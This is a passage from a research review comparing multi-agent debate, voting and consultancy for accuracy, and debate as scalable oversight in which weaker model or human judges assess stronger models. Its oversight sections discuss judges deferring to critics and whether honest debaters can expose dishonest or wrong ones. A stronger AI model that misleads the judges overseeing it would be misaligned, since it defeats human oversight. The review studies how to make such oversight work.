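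| Model and benchmark | One answer | Debate | Revising alone | Unrelated explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
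| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Agents that revised alone did better than debating agents in all six rows, although debate looks impressive in several of them when compared with a single answer. By the paper's count, debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, and most of the extra tokens were read rather than written. On GSM-Hard, the Qwen debaters wrote 2,428 tokens per problem and the isolated agents 2,336, but the debaters read about five times as many. So for this model, debate was no better even counting only the tokens written.

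Some of the differences are less certain than they look, because five of the six rows use 100 questions run three times and the margins of error treat these as 300 separate questions. Even with these understated margins, debate and revising alone did not differ significantly for Llama.

The models failed in different ways. On GSM-Hard, Ministral agents with a right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the other agents' responses. Qwen agents abandoned only 6.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.8% of their wrong ones, so individual agents tended to improve. But they also agreed with one another more than the isolated agents did (83.5% against 73.0%), which left less room for the final vote to correct mistakes. The debaters saw only about 140 tokens of each explanation, so they may have had trouble spotting mistakes in the reasoning.

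In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) compared debate with both alternatives, limiting each method to 960 tokens per question. The model could use them for one answer, for three answers of up to 320 tokens each and a vote, or for a debate in which two agents argued for three rounds and a moderator decided. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several passages.

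| Model and benchmark | One answer | Vote among three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MuSiQue | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MuSiQue | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Debate came first only in the top row, where it beat voting by ten questions out of 300. It got 47 questions right that voting got wrong, and voting got 37 right that debate got wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Debate also used far more of its token allowance. On MuSiQue, it used a median of 422 to 518 tokens, depending on the model, compared with 26 to 117 for voting.

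The GSM8K rows also have problems. Ministral's vote did much worse than its single answer, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the sampling temperature was too high for arithmetic. In the debates, each agent had only 192 tokens for its opening answer, which may have been too few for some problems.

Their most useful finding is that debate helped Llama on MuSiQue only when all three votes differed. In those cases, debate scored 35% and the vote 16%. When at least two votes agreed, debate did slightly worse than voting. A system that debated only when all three differed scored 45.0%, compared with 43.7% for always debating, but the gain was not statistically significant. Three different answers amount to a tie, so a few more votes might also have helped, but the experiment didn't test this.

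The third study is more favourable to debate. In a paper for a student workshop at the ACL conference in July 2026, Wunderlich and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to test debate, voting and mixture-of-agents on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In mixture-of-agents, several agents answer the question, then each agent in a second layer reads all the answers and writes an improved one. Further layers do the same until a final agent combines the last set of answers. Each layer reads only the previous layer's output, so the prompts don't keep growing as they do in a debate.

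| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | one answer | 64.3% |
| Voting | ten answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | four agents, two rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | five agents, four layers | 71.4% |

Debate therefore beat voting by 1.3 points, and mixture-of-agents beat voting by 2.7. These are each method's best scores with up to about 20 times the compute of one answer, so the methods used similar but not identical amounts. The difference matters little here because voting had stopped improving at around ten answers.

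A lead of 1.3 points is 13 questions. If debate and voting disagreed on a tenth of the questions, a lead of 13 would be within the range of chance, but one of 27 would not. Selection also favored the multi-agent methods, because the table lists each method's highest score and most of the 34 settings tested were multi-agent. The result for mixture-of-agents is more convincing because it also did well on a second benchmark.

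### Why the results differ

One reason is how the studies counted the tokens that models read. Wunderlich and colleagues estimated running time from the speed of the chips and the time needed to load the model's weights from memory. With the hardware and batch size they assumed, reading a token takes about a twelfth as long as writing one. The three-agent debate from an earlier section was equivalent to 25 votes when reading and writing counted equally, but would be equivalent to 11 by this measure. The counting method can't explain the whole result, though, because extra votes would not have closed the gap.

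The size of the compute budget matters too. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting for budgets up to about three times the compute of a single answer, and the advantage of mixture-of-agents appeared at larger budgets. In their debates, adding agents helped up to four, while adding rounds made little difference or made results worse. Choi and colleagues also found that accuracy tended to fall as debates went on. Bertalanič and Fortuna's ten-agent debates had a large budget, but much of it was used for rereading.

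Debate's advantage over a vote may also depend on how hard the questions are. Voting can't correct the model's most common answer when it is wrong, but reading a better argument might. Wunderlich and colleagues sorted questions by how often the model solved them in 20 attempts. With 15 to 20 times the compute, accuracy rose from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy questions, from 53.0% to 61.5% on medium ones and from 8.4% to 17.4% on hard ones. These figures combine all the methods, so they show where extra compute helps but not where debate beats a vote. On the formal logic questions used by Choi and colleagues, which were hard for both their models, debate led by less than two points.

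The unfavourable 2026 studies used models with seven or eight billion parameters, and a larger model may be better at recognising good reasoning, but model size may matter less than this suggests. Wunderlich and colleagues repeated their MMLU-Pro tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama and report that well-configured multi-agent methods were again more efficient than single-agent ones. This result combines debate and mixture-of-agents, so it doesn't show that debate alone beat voting with the smaller model. Choi and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model and found no advantage for debate, but the vote already scored 94.3% on one of their two benchmarks, which left little room for improvement.

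The most popular remedy for debate's weaknesses is to mix models, since their mistakes should overlap less. Du and colleagues tried this on 20 maths problems. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, solved 11 alone, ChatGPT solved 14, and a debate between them solved 17. Zhang and colleagues had agents pick at random between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for each response. The original debate method averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks with this mix, compared with 74.3% when GPT-4o-mini debated itself and 69.9% when Llama did.

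The mixed debate did better than debates within one model, which looks like a benefit from diversity, but it did no better than one answer from the stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, which averaged 77.0% with a single chain of thought. To credit the debate itself, an experimenter would also need to compare it with a vote among answers from both models.

Mixing models can lower accuracy if one is much weaker than the others. A mixture-of-agents with three large and two small Llama models reached 67.5% accuracy. Using only the three large models gave 70.1%, with fewer layers and less compute.

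### One longer chain of thought

Tran and Kiela compared multi-agent systems with a single agent that had the whole budget of thinking tokens to itself. They used two benchmarks of multi-hop questions, which require several facts in succession, such as finding a film's director, then that person's birthplace, then the river that runs through it. They tested five ways of dividing the work:

- **Sequential:** a planner splits the question into steps, and agents carry them out in order.
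- **Subtasks:** a planner splits it into independent parts, and agents work on them in parallel.
- **Roles:** two agents try to solve the question, one extracts facts and one looks for pitfalls.
- **Debate:** two agents answer and criticise each other, and a judge picks an answer.
- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently, and a judge picks an answer.

The table gives average accuracy over both benchmarks and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

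| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With 1,000 tokens, the single agent led every alternative by at least three points. With 10,000, three of the five almost caught up, but they also used more of the budget. Dividing a small budget works poorly on such questions because each agent may run out of tokens before it reaches the last fact. On mathematics, as an earlier section described, several parallel lines of thought did better than extending one that had already reached a conclusion. A longer chain is the better use of tokens while the model still has steps to work through, but after that a new attempt may be better.

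The exception at 100 tokens comes mainly from Gemini. Debate led there by 13.8 points with the two Gemini models and by 2.2 with the two open models, whose reasoning Tran and Kiela could actually cut off. On MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash returned an average of 124 words of reasoning as a single agent and 512 in a debate, though both had a nominal limit of 100 tokens. A limit that small also left the single agent almost no room to reason. The result is therefore weak evidence about debate at limits people would use.

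Debate's one fairly consistent success was with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where it beat the ordinary single agent at all six token budgets tested. At 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. But a single agent told to consider several interpretations before answering scored 45.5%, so a large part of the gap came from thinking that the ordinary prompt did not elicit.

These debates also tested a limited version of the method. The prompts told debaters to reason privately and output only a final answer, so each critic saw its opponent's answer but not the reasoning behind it. Debates that share full reasoning might do better, though the ones discussed above mostly did not.

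### Does dividing the work lose information?

Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. It rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing a piece of data can't add information about where it came from. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that agents write on the basis of C. Then

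$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. An ideal reasoner with access to C can therefore do at least as well as one that sees only M, since it could always write M for itself and continue from there.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't cover how hard the answer is to compute. The product of two large primes contains all the information needed to find them, yet finding them can take enormous work. A message that states the primes adds no information in this sense, but it saves that work. The same argument would imply that a chain of thought can't help, because the model generates it from the question. But chains of thought help a great deal in practice, because they make information that was already there easier to use.

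The premise also fits some designs badly. The argument compares a reasoner that sees C with one that sees only M, but the final judge in these debates saw the question as well as both answers, so it lost no information from the question. The argument applies better to pipelines where later agents rely on earlier agents' summaries.

Even there, lost information explained only a minority of the failures. Tran and Kiela examined the 124 MuSiQue questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right as a single agent but wrong as a sequence of agents. In 23 of them, the right answer appeared in the agents' reasoning but not in their final answer. In the other 101, the agents never wrote it down. They tended to consider about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent did, and to drift away from the question. On another 72 questions, the wider search helped, and only the sequential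 agents were right.

The argument also depends on a model making perfect use of its context, and Tran and Kiela tested what happens when it can't. They gave Qwen3-30B a budget of 1,000 tokens and damaged its reasoning text before it answered. When they masked 30% of the words or replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead. At 70%, the sequential agents did better. When they deleted words or added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed at least slightly ahead even at the highest level of damage. Dividing the work may help when the context is badly damaged, but people rarely give a model text in which most of the words are wrong. A more realistic test would use very long documents.

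Tran and Kiela did not test tasks that involve searching or using tools, and the results there may be different. They cite *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, in which Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that at equal compute, multiple agents mainly helped weaker models and helped on harder tasks, and that the benefit shrank or reversed as models improved. Coordinating the agents uses part of the compute budget, and a stronger model needs them less.

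Anthropic's multi-agent research tool, whose success its engineers attributed mainly to token use, differs from the debates above because its agents search for different documents. Their reports can contain facts that no other agent has read, so the data-processing argument, which applies when messages only rework a shared context, doesn't apply here. But a single agent could run the same searches one after another. Whether several agents do it better depends on how well one agent handles everything it has found, and a fair test would give it the same search tool and the same number of tokens.

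## What does debate give a model judge beyond more argument?

An oversight debate succeeds if a weaker judge reaches the right verdict. Moving from consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed, to debate gives the judge several things at once: a second speaker, often more text, a case for the opposing answer, and each side's refutation of the other. If the speakers have a document that the judge can't read, the second speaker may also quote more of it. A separate comparison isolates the effect of each change.

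| Component | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| More text | Debate and consultancy with the same total word limit |
| A case for the opposing answer | One consultant, or two who argue for different answers |
| Both cases side by side | Two consultants judged separately, or together |
| Refutation | Two consultants judged together, or two debaters who read each other's arguments |
| Hidden evidence | Debates about a text the judge can't read, or about material the judge can see |

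### Debates about a hidden text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported one of the first strong results for debate between language models. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset of long texts, and each had two possible answers. The debaters could read the story, typically about 7,000 tokens long, but the judge could not. A tool marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Model judges were right 48% of the time without help, 54% with a consultant and 76% with a debate. A judge that could read the story scored 92.5%.

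Longer transcripts can't explain debate's lead over consultancy, because Khan and colleagues limited both to 900 words. A consultant wrote three speeches of up to 300 words, while two debaters each wrote three of up to 150 words. Debate still used somewhat more compute, because writing six speeches meant processing the story twice as often as writing three.

A bigger problem is that consultancy was a weak baseline. The experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and the judge tended to accept whichever answer the consultant argued for. Arnesen, Rein and Michael point out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that Khan's judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. A judge that agrees with 90 consultants in 100 must agree with at least 40 of the 50 who are wrong, so it can't be right more than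 60% of the time. In a debate, the judge can't agree with both sides, so the same bias lowers its accuracy much less. This also helps explain why more persuasive consultants made Khan's judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate.

### Three kinds of consultancy

Arnesen and colleagues tested where debate's advantage comes from. They also used QuALITY and hid the story from the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo. Before they fine-tuned it on human verdicts, this judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. The debaters and consultants were versions of Llama 3 8B, trained to persuade the judge. The experiment compared debate with ordinary (single) consultancy and two stronger baselines.

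In ensembled consultancy, one consultant argues for each answer, the judge rates each case separately, and the experimenters average the ratings. Suppose the judge is 80% confident in answer A after reading the case for A, and 70% confident in B after reading the case for B. The second rating leaves 30% for A, so A averages 55% and wins. The judge believed both consultants, but the average still shows which case was stronger. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together and gives one verdict. Neither consultant sees the other's argument, so neither can rebut it.

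Arnesen and colleagues tested 433 questions. They counted a question as easy if an early version of the debater chose the right answer when asked to pick one to defend.

| Protocol | What the judge reads | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Two speeches for one answer | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Two speeches for each answer, separately | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
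| Double consultancy | Two speeches for each answer, together | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | Two speeches for each answer, the second written after reading the opponent's first | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate led single consultancy by nine points. Four of those points came from having a case for each answer, three from reading the cases together, and at most the remaining two from refutation. Double consultancy and debate both consist of four speeches, so comparing them also comes close to matching compute.

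Even the two points may not come from refutation, because the models differed as well as the protocol. The consultants had trained to persuade a judge on their own, and the debaters against an opponent. Over training, the debaters almost doubled the number of words they quoted from the story, while the consultants quoted fewer. The debaters may have given the judge more evidence without refuting anything. Arnesen and colleagues also trained models for one-turn debates, in which neither side can reply to the other, and judges were just as accurate.

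Refutation might still matter on hard questions, where debate led double consultancy by 3.7 points, compared with 0.3 on easy ones. But there were only about 150 hard questions, so the 3.7-point lead amounts to five or six questions.

### Letting the consultant choose its answer

Single consultancy is also handicapped because it forces the consultant to defend a wrong answer half the time. A deployed model would normally argue for the answer it considers right, as open consultancy allows.

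Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested the assigned and open versions on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and consultant and four models as judges. With assigned answers, debate did better than consultancy on every task. To compare the open versions, they used only the consultancies and debates in which the consultant or one of the debaters defended the answer the model would have chosen itself. In this comparison, debate no longer had an overall lead. Judges were more accurate with open consultancy on tasks with a hidden article. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with either, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

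This happened because the consultant chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, so a judge could score well just by agreeing. In a debate, judges were much more likely to notice when the chosen answer was wrong, but also somewhat more likely to reject it when it was right.

An invented example shows how this can leave overall accuracy unchanged. Suppose the stronger model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. A judge that always agrees with it scores 84%. A judge that, after a debate, rejects 8 of the 16 wrong answers and 8 of the 84 right ones also scores 84%. The second judge is more useful for oversight because it catches half of the errors, while the first catches none. Experimenters should therefore report judges' accuracy on right and wrong answers separately.

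### When the judge can see everything

Hiding a text from the judge gives the debaters more information than the judge, but it doesn't make them more capable. Kenton and colleagues also tested debate on mathematics, logic, general knowledge and science questions, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate helped much less on these questions. Compared with having the judge answer directly, it helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and reduced the accuracy of both the weakest judge and the strongest, which was the same model as the debaters. On the tasks with a hidden article, judges did best when they could read the article themselves, so much of debate's benefit in those tasks seems to come from the quotations.

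Results with newer models are also mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known technologies, with no hidden evidence. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% before the debate to 90% after it. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

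The most positive result without hidden evidence comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). It uses a different kind of debate, in which a strong model, the proposer, writes a solution and a second copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. The two then exchange further speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The critic can agree with the proposer, so neither model has to argue against its own assessment. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

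In May 2026 they reported results for five pairs of debater and judge on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In these puzzles, the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. They measured performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and wrong solutions. If 61% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything scores 61% on accuracy but only 38% on macro-F1.

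*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, rewritten June 2026) added three tests on mathematics. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 as a percentage. In the "answer alone" column, the judge saw the solution without any argument about it.

| Debater and judge | Task | Answer alone | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
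| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Maths | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Maths | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Maths | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

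On logic and code, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three pairs and made no detectable difference for the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair depended partly on the judge's prompt, which told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own checks. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better in consultancy and about the same in debate, so the gain fell to 7.3 points.

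The gains came mainly from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. With the Gemini pair, for example, the judge approved a wrong solution on 18.3% of puzzles in consultancy and 8.3% in debate.

The maths results are weaker than they look. Debate beat consultancy for all three pairs, but consultancy was a poor baseline there, since letting the proposer defend its solution lowered the judge's score by 7 to 11 points compared with showing the solution alone. Only the larger Qwen pair scored higher with debate than with the solution alone. For the other two pairs, debate at best recovered the points lost when the proposer defended its solution. On logic and code, the three pairs that gained from debate also scored 15 to 19 points higher than with the solution alone.

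Speeches after the critic's opening added almost nothing. For the three pairs that gained on logic and code, judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. also found that extra rounds did not help. So the useful component here is an independent critique, and the exchange that follows seems unnecessary, at least for models not trained to debate.

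### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues argue that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

A critic helped the judge on one programming problem, which asked for a tree with n points in which certain sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the correct lower bound, the judge built its own small test case, found that the program failed it, and rejected the program.

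With the gpt-oss pair, a critic correctly objected that another program would fail when the input was zero. The judge replied that the code handled zero as a special case, which it did not, and approved the program.

There is good evidence for the first condition. In both pairs that gained nothing on code, the critic was about as good as the judge at classifying solutions. Elasky and colleagues also tested it more directly by rerunning the larger Qwen pair's code verdicts with the 122-billion-parameter model as the judge. Consultancy's score rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while debate's hardly changed. Debate's lead shrank from 14 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt, it shrank to 1.9, which could be chance.

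The evidence for the second condition is less convincing. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own checking. In the three pairs that gained, the judge had done so for at least 91% of the correct verdicts in debate. For the gpt-oss judge, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for the smallest Qwen judge from 67% to 53%. But nobody compared Opus's reviews with human reviews. These two pairs also failed the first condition, so the five pairs can't show whether checking matters separately.

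### Was it the extra compute?

Debate adds a critic, which uses more compute. To control for this, Elasky and colleagues tested adding a second consultant on two of the pairs. For the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points, which could be chance (95% interval −1.5 to 5.6). For the smaller Qwen pair, it fell by 5.6 points. They concluded that the extra compute did not explain debate's gain on code.

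This control supports a narrower conclusion. It covered only two pairs, and the smaller Qwen pair had shown no gain from debate on code, so there was no gain to explain. The logic puzzles had no such control. The second consultant also wrote and defended its own solution, so the judge had two solutions to assess instead of a second opinion on one. All the extra generation went to this consultant, so the control did not test giving the judge several attempts at its verdict or a larger thinking budget.

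Their token counts provide better evidence. For the three pairs that gained, scores were 13 to 15 points higher with the critic's opening alone than with full consultancy, and total token use was 20% to 36% lower, so extra compute can't explain the gain. But consultancy may be a bad way to use tokens, so the comparison doesn't show that a critic is better than the best alternative.

An obvious alternative to debate is to have the judge assess the solution several times and take a majority vote. For the larger Qwen pair on code, judging a solution without any argument used 21,100 tokens and a full debate used 60,300, so three verdicts would use about as many tokens as one debate. The judge was 78.3% accurate when it saw only the solution. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every problem, a vote of three would raise that to 87.9%, the same accuracy as with debate.

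However, the judge erred far more often on wrong solutions, approving about 65% of them and rejecting only about 6% of the right ones. If those rates applied to every solution in each group, a majority of three votes would approve about 71% of the wrong solutions and reject about 1% of the right ones. Overall accuracy would be roughly 80%, far below the debate's.

This is an estimate, since nobody has run the vote. Carro and colleagues did test panels of three to seven model judges, who voted or deliberated after reading debates, and found no significant improvement. Kenton and colleagues found that asking the judge to write a chain of thought before its verdict made no difference or made results worse, but their judges were 2024 models. A current judge with a much larger thinking budget and no critic might do better.

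### Why not let the critic decide?

If a critic helps only when it is better than the judge, the simplest alternative is to accept the critic's verdict and drop the judge. Elasky and colleagues report how often the critic and the judge were each right, so the two can be compared.

| Debater and judge | Task | Judge, answer alone | Judge in debate | Critic's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 75.8% | 91.7% | 90.9% |
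| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 63.0% | 80.7% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 78.3% | 87.9% | 89.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 83.3% | 83.1% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 74.9% | 77.6% | 76.4% |

In the three pairs that gained, the judge ended up about as accurate as the critic. It did slightly better on logic, by about three puzzles at most, and slightly worse on code. Anyone who trusts the stronger model could therefore get nearly the same accuracy without a judge.

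In oversight, though, the stronger model is the one that people don't yet trust. A judge is useful if it can resist a critic that is wrong or dishonest, and the evidence on this is discouraging. On code, the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall (a measure of how many cases it classified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of this drop must come from question difficulty, because critics make more mistakes on hard questions. But in their June account, Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judge was "likely just rubber stamping" the critic's view, despite instructions to check for itself. This conclusion fits poorly with the high rates of checking in their paper, unless much of the checking didn't affect the verdict.

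The critics in these experiments also had no incentive to mislead anyone. In a comment on the June account, Julian Michael, one of Arnesen's co-authors, objected that the protocol was a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues agreed that it is not adversarial. Their result shows that a second opinion can improve a judge's verdicts, but it doesn't test whether an honest debater can expose a liar, which is the claim the safety argument for debate depends on.

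### Resolving the disagreement first

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues tried removing the contest from debate. Two strong models with different answers look for the specific premise or step on which they disagree. After each turn, either model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weak judge then gives a verdict.

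The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two models had initially answered correctly. The table gives average accuracy with two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
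| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The stronger consultant's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average, but debate was a weak baseline. It did no better than choosing at random between the two models' answers, which would score 50%. Double consultancy, which had the same number of turns but no refutation, beat debate by 7.8 points. In Arnesen's experiment, the effect of refutation was two points or less, but here reading the other side's arguments seems to have made results worse. The debaters could not change their answers, so one of them had to keep defending a wrong answer for five turns.

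Disagreement resolution beat double consultancy with one pair of models and lost to it with the other. It also scored slightly lower on average than the stronger consultant's first answer, although a user would need to know in advance which consultant was stronger to rely on that answer.

The judge had little effect on the result. The two models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their joint answer in 605 of 607 cases. This explains why the method's advantage over debate appeared with the weakest judges, since a judge that can't follow the arguments does better if it doesn't have to choose between them. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, the method beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest of three judges but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger ones. But a judge that accepts whatever two models agree on offers no protection if both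 are wrong or dishonest, and Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are generally honest.

### The missing control

The experiments give good evidence that model judges benefit from quotations from text they could not otherwise read, from an argument for each answer, and from a critique by a model that is better at the task. None of them shows a clear benefit from refutation. It is also unclear whether a critic's reasons help the judge, or whether the better model's choice of answer would be enough on its own.

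The most informative test would be to give the judge the critic's verdict, "agree" or "disagree", without the argument. If the judge's accuracy rose as much as it does with the argument, the argument would be unnecessary, and the judge would only be deferring to a better classifier. Any shortfall would measure how much the critic's reasons help.

Experimenters should report this separately for cases where the critic is right and cases where it is wrong, and include critics instructed to defend the wrong verdict. Reasons that help the judge accept a correct critic might also make a wrong one more convincing. Reasons help oversight only if they make the judge more likely to follow a correct critic than a wrong one. For the existing critics, the test would take little compute because the solutions and critiques are already saved and only the judge would have to run again.

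## Do human judges gain from debate itself or from more material and time?

Tests of debate with human judges should match the judges' effort with and without debate, including how long they spend, how many words they read, how many questions they ask and how hard they try. A debate can increase all of these even if the opposition between the speakers doesn't itself improve judgments. Two speakers usually write more than one, and people may slow down when experts disagree but quickly accept a single confident answer.

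A matched-effort control would give both groups the same amount of expert text, access to evidence, chances to ask questions, minimum time and pay. Time is hard to match because it partly depends on the procedure. If debates make people read more carefully, that is a real benefit, but a timer that stops them answering too soon might have the same effect. Experimenters also need to record what judges believe beforehand, because judges who already know the answer can get it right without help.

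### Stories the judge has not read

The earliest tests found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote convincing cases for a right answer and a wrong one. Judges who had not read the whole text chose between the answers no more accurately with these arguments than without them. As Arnesen and colleagues point out, a one-turn debate looks the same to the judge as double consultancy, because neither side can reply. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges who also read counter-arguments still did only about as well as judges who read no arguments, so giving people more to read is not always enough.

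Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a much better result with questions from the same dataset, QuALITY, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Nineteen people, most of them student competitive debaters, served as both debaters and judges. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters, and the judge saw only the arguments and short quotations. Each debater could write 750 characters per round, up to 250 of them quoted. A consultant could write and quote twice as much, so both procedures allowed the same amount of text and evidence per round. Judges could ask questions in both.

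Judges also decided when to stop. They earned an hourly wage whatever their score, so they had no financial reason to rush, but they competed on a leaderboard that penalised long sessions:

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

Here p is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and t is the number of extra rounds the judge asked for. A judge at 80% would gain from another round only if it raised p to about 83%.

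Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The debates were 68% as long as the consultancies and contained 61% as much quoted evidence, so extra material can't explain their advantage. Prior knowledge can't explain it either, because the stories were fiction and judges began 91% of debates giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

This is the best-controlled of the human experiments, but it has two weaknesses. Consultancy was a weak baseline because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The researchers also added consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, when participants had more practice at judging and at misleading judges. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate and consultancy did equally well. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving for the difference to appear.

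### Claims people already have opinions about

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate with judges who had strong prior beliefs. The study recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims such as whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the advisers and could cite reference sources. Each session had three rounds in which the judge could ask questions. A debate had two advisers and so contained six speeches, while a consultancy had one adviser and contained three. Sessions took about 11 minutes on average, but that figure combines both formats, so it doesn't show whether judges spent longer on debates.

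Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Most of the difference came from judges with mainstream views, whose final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. The sceptics' 4.7-point difference could be due to chance. The published version adds claims about climate change and puts debate's overall advantage at 4% to 10%.

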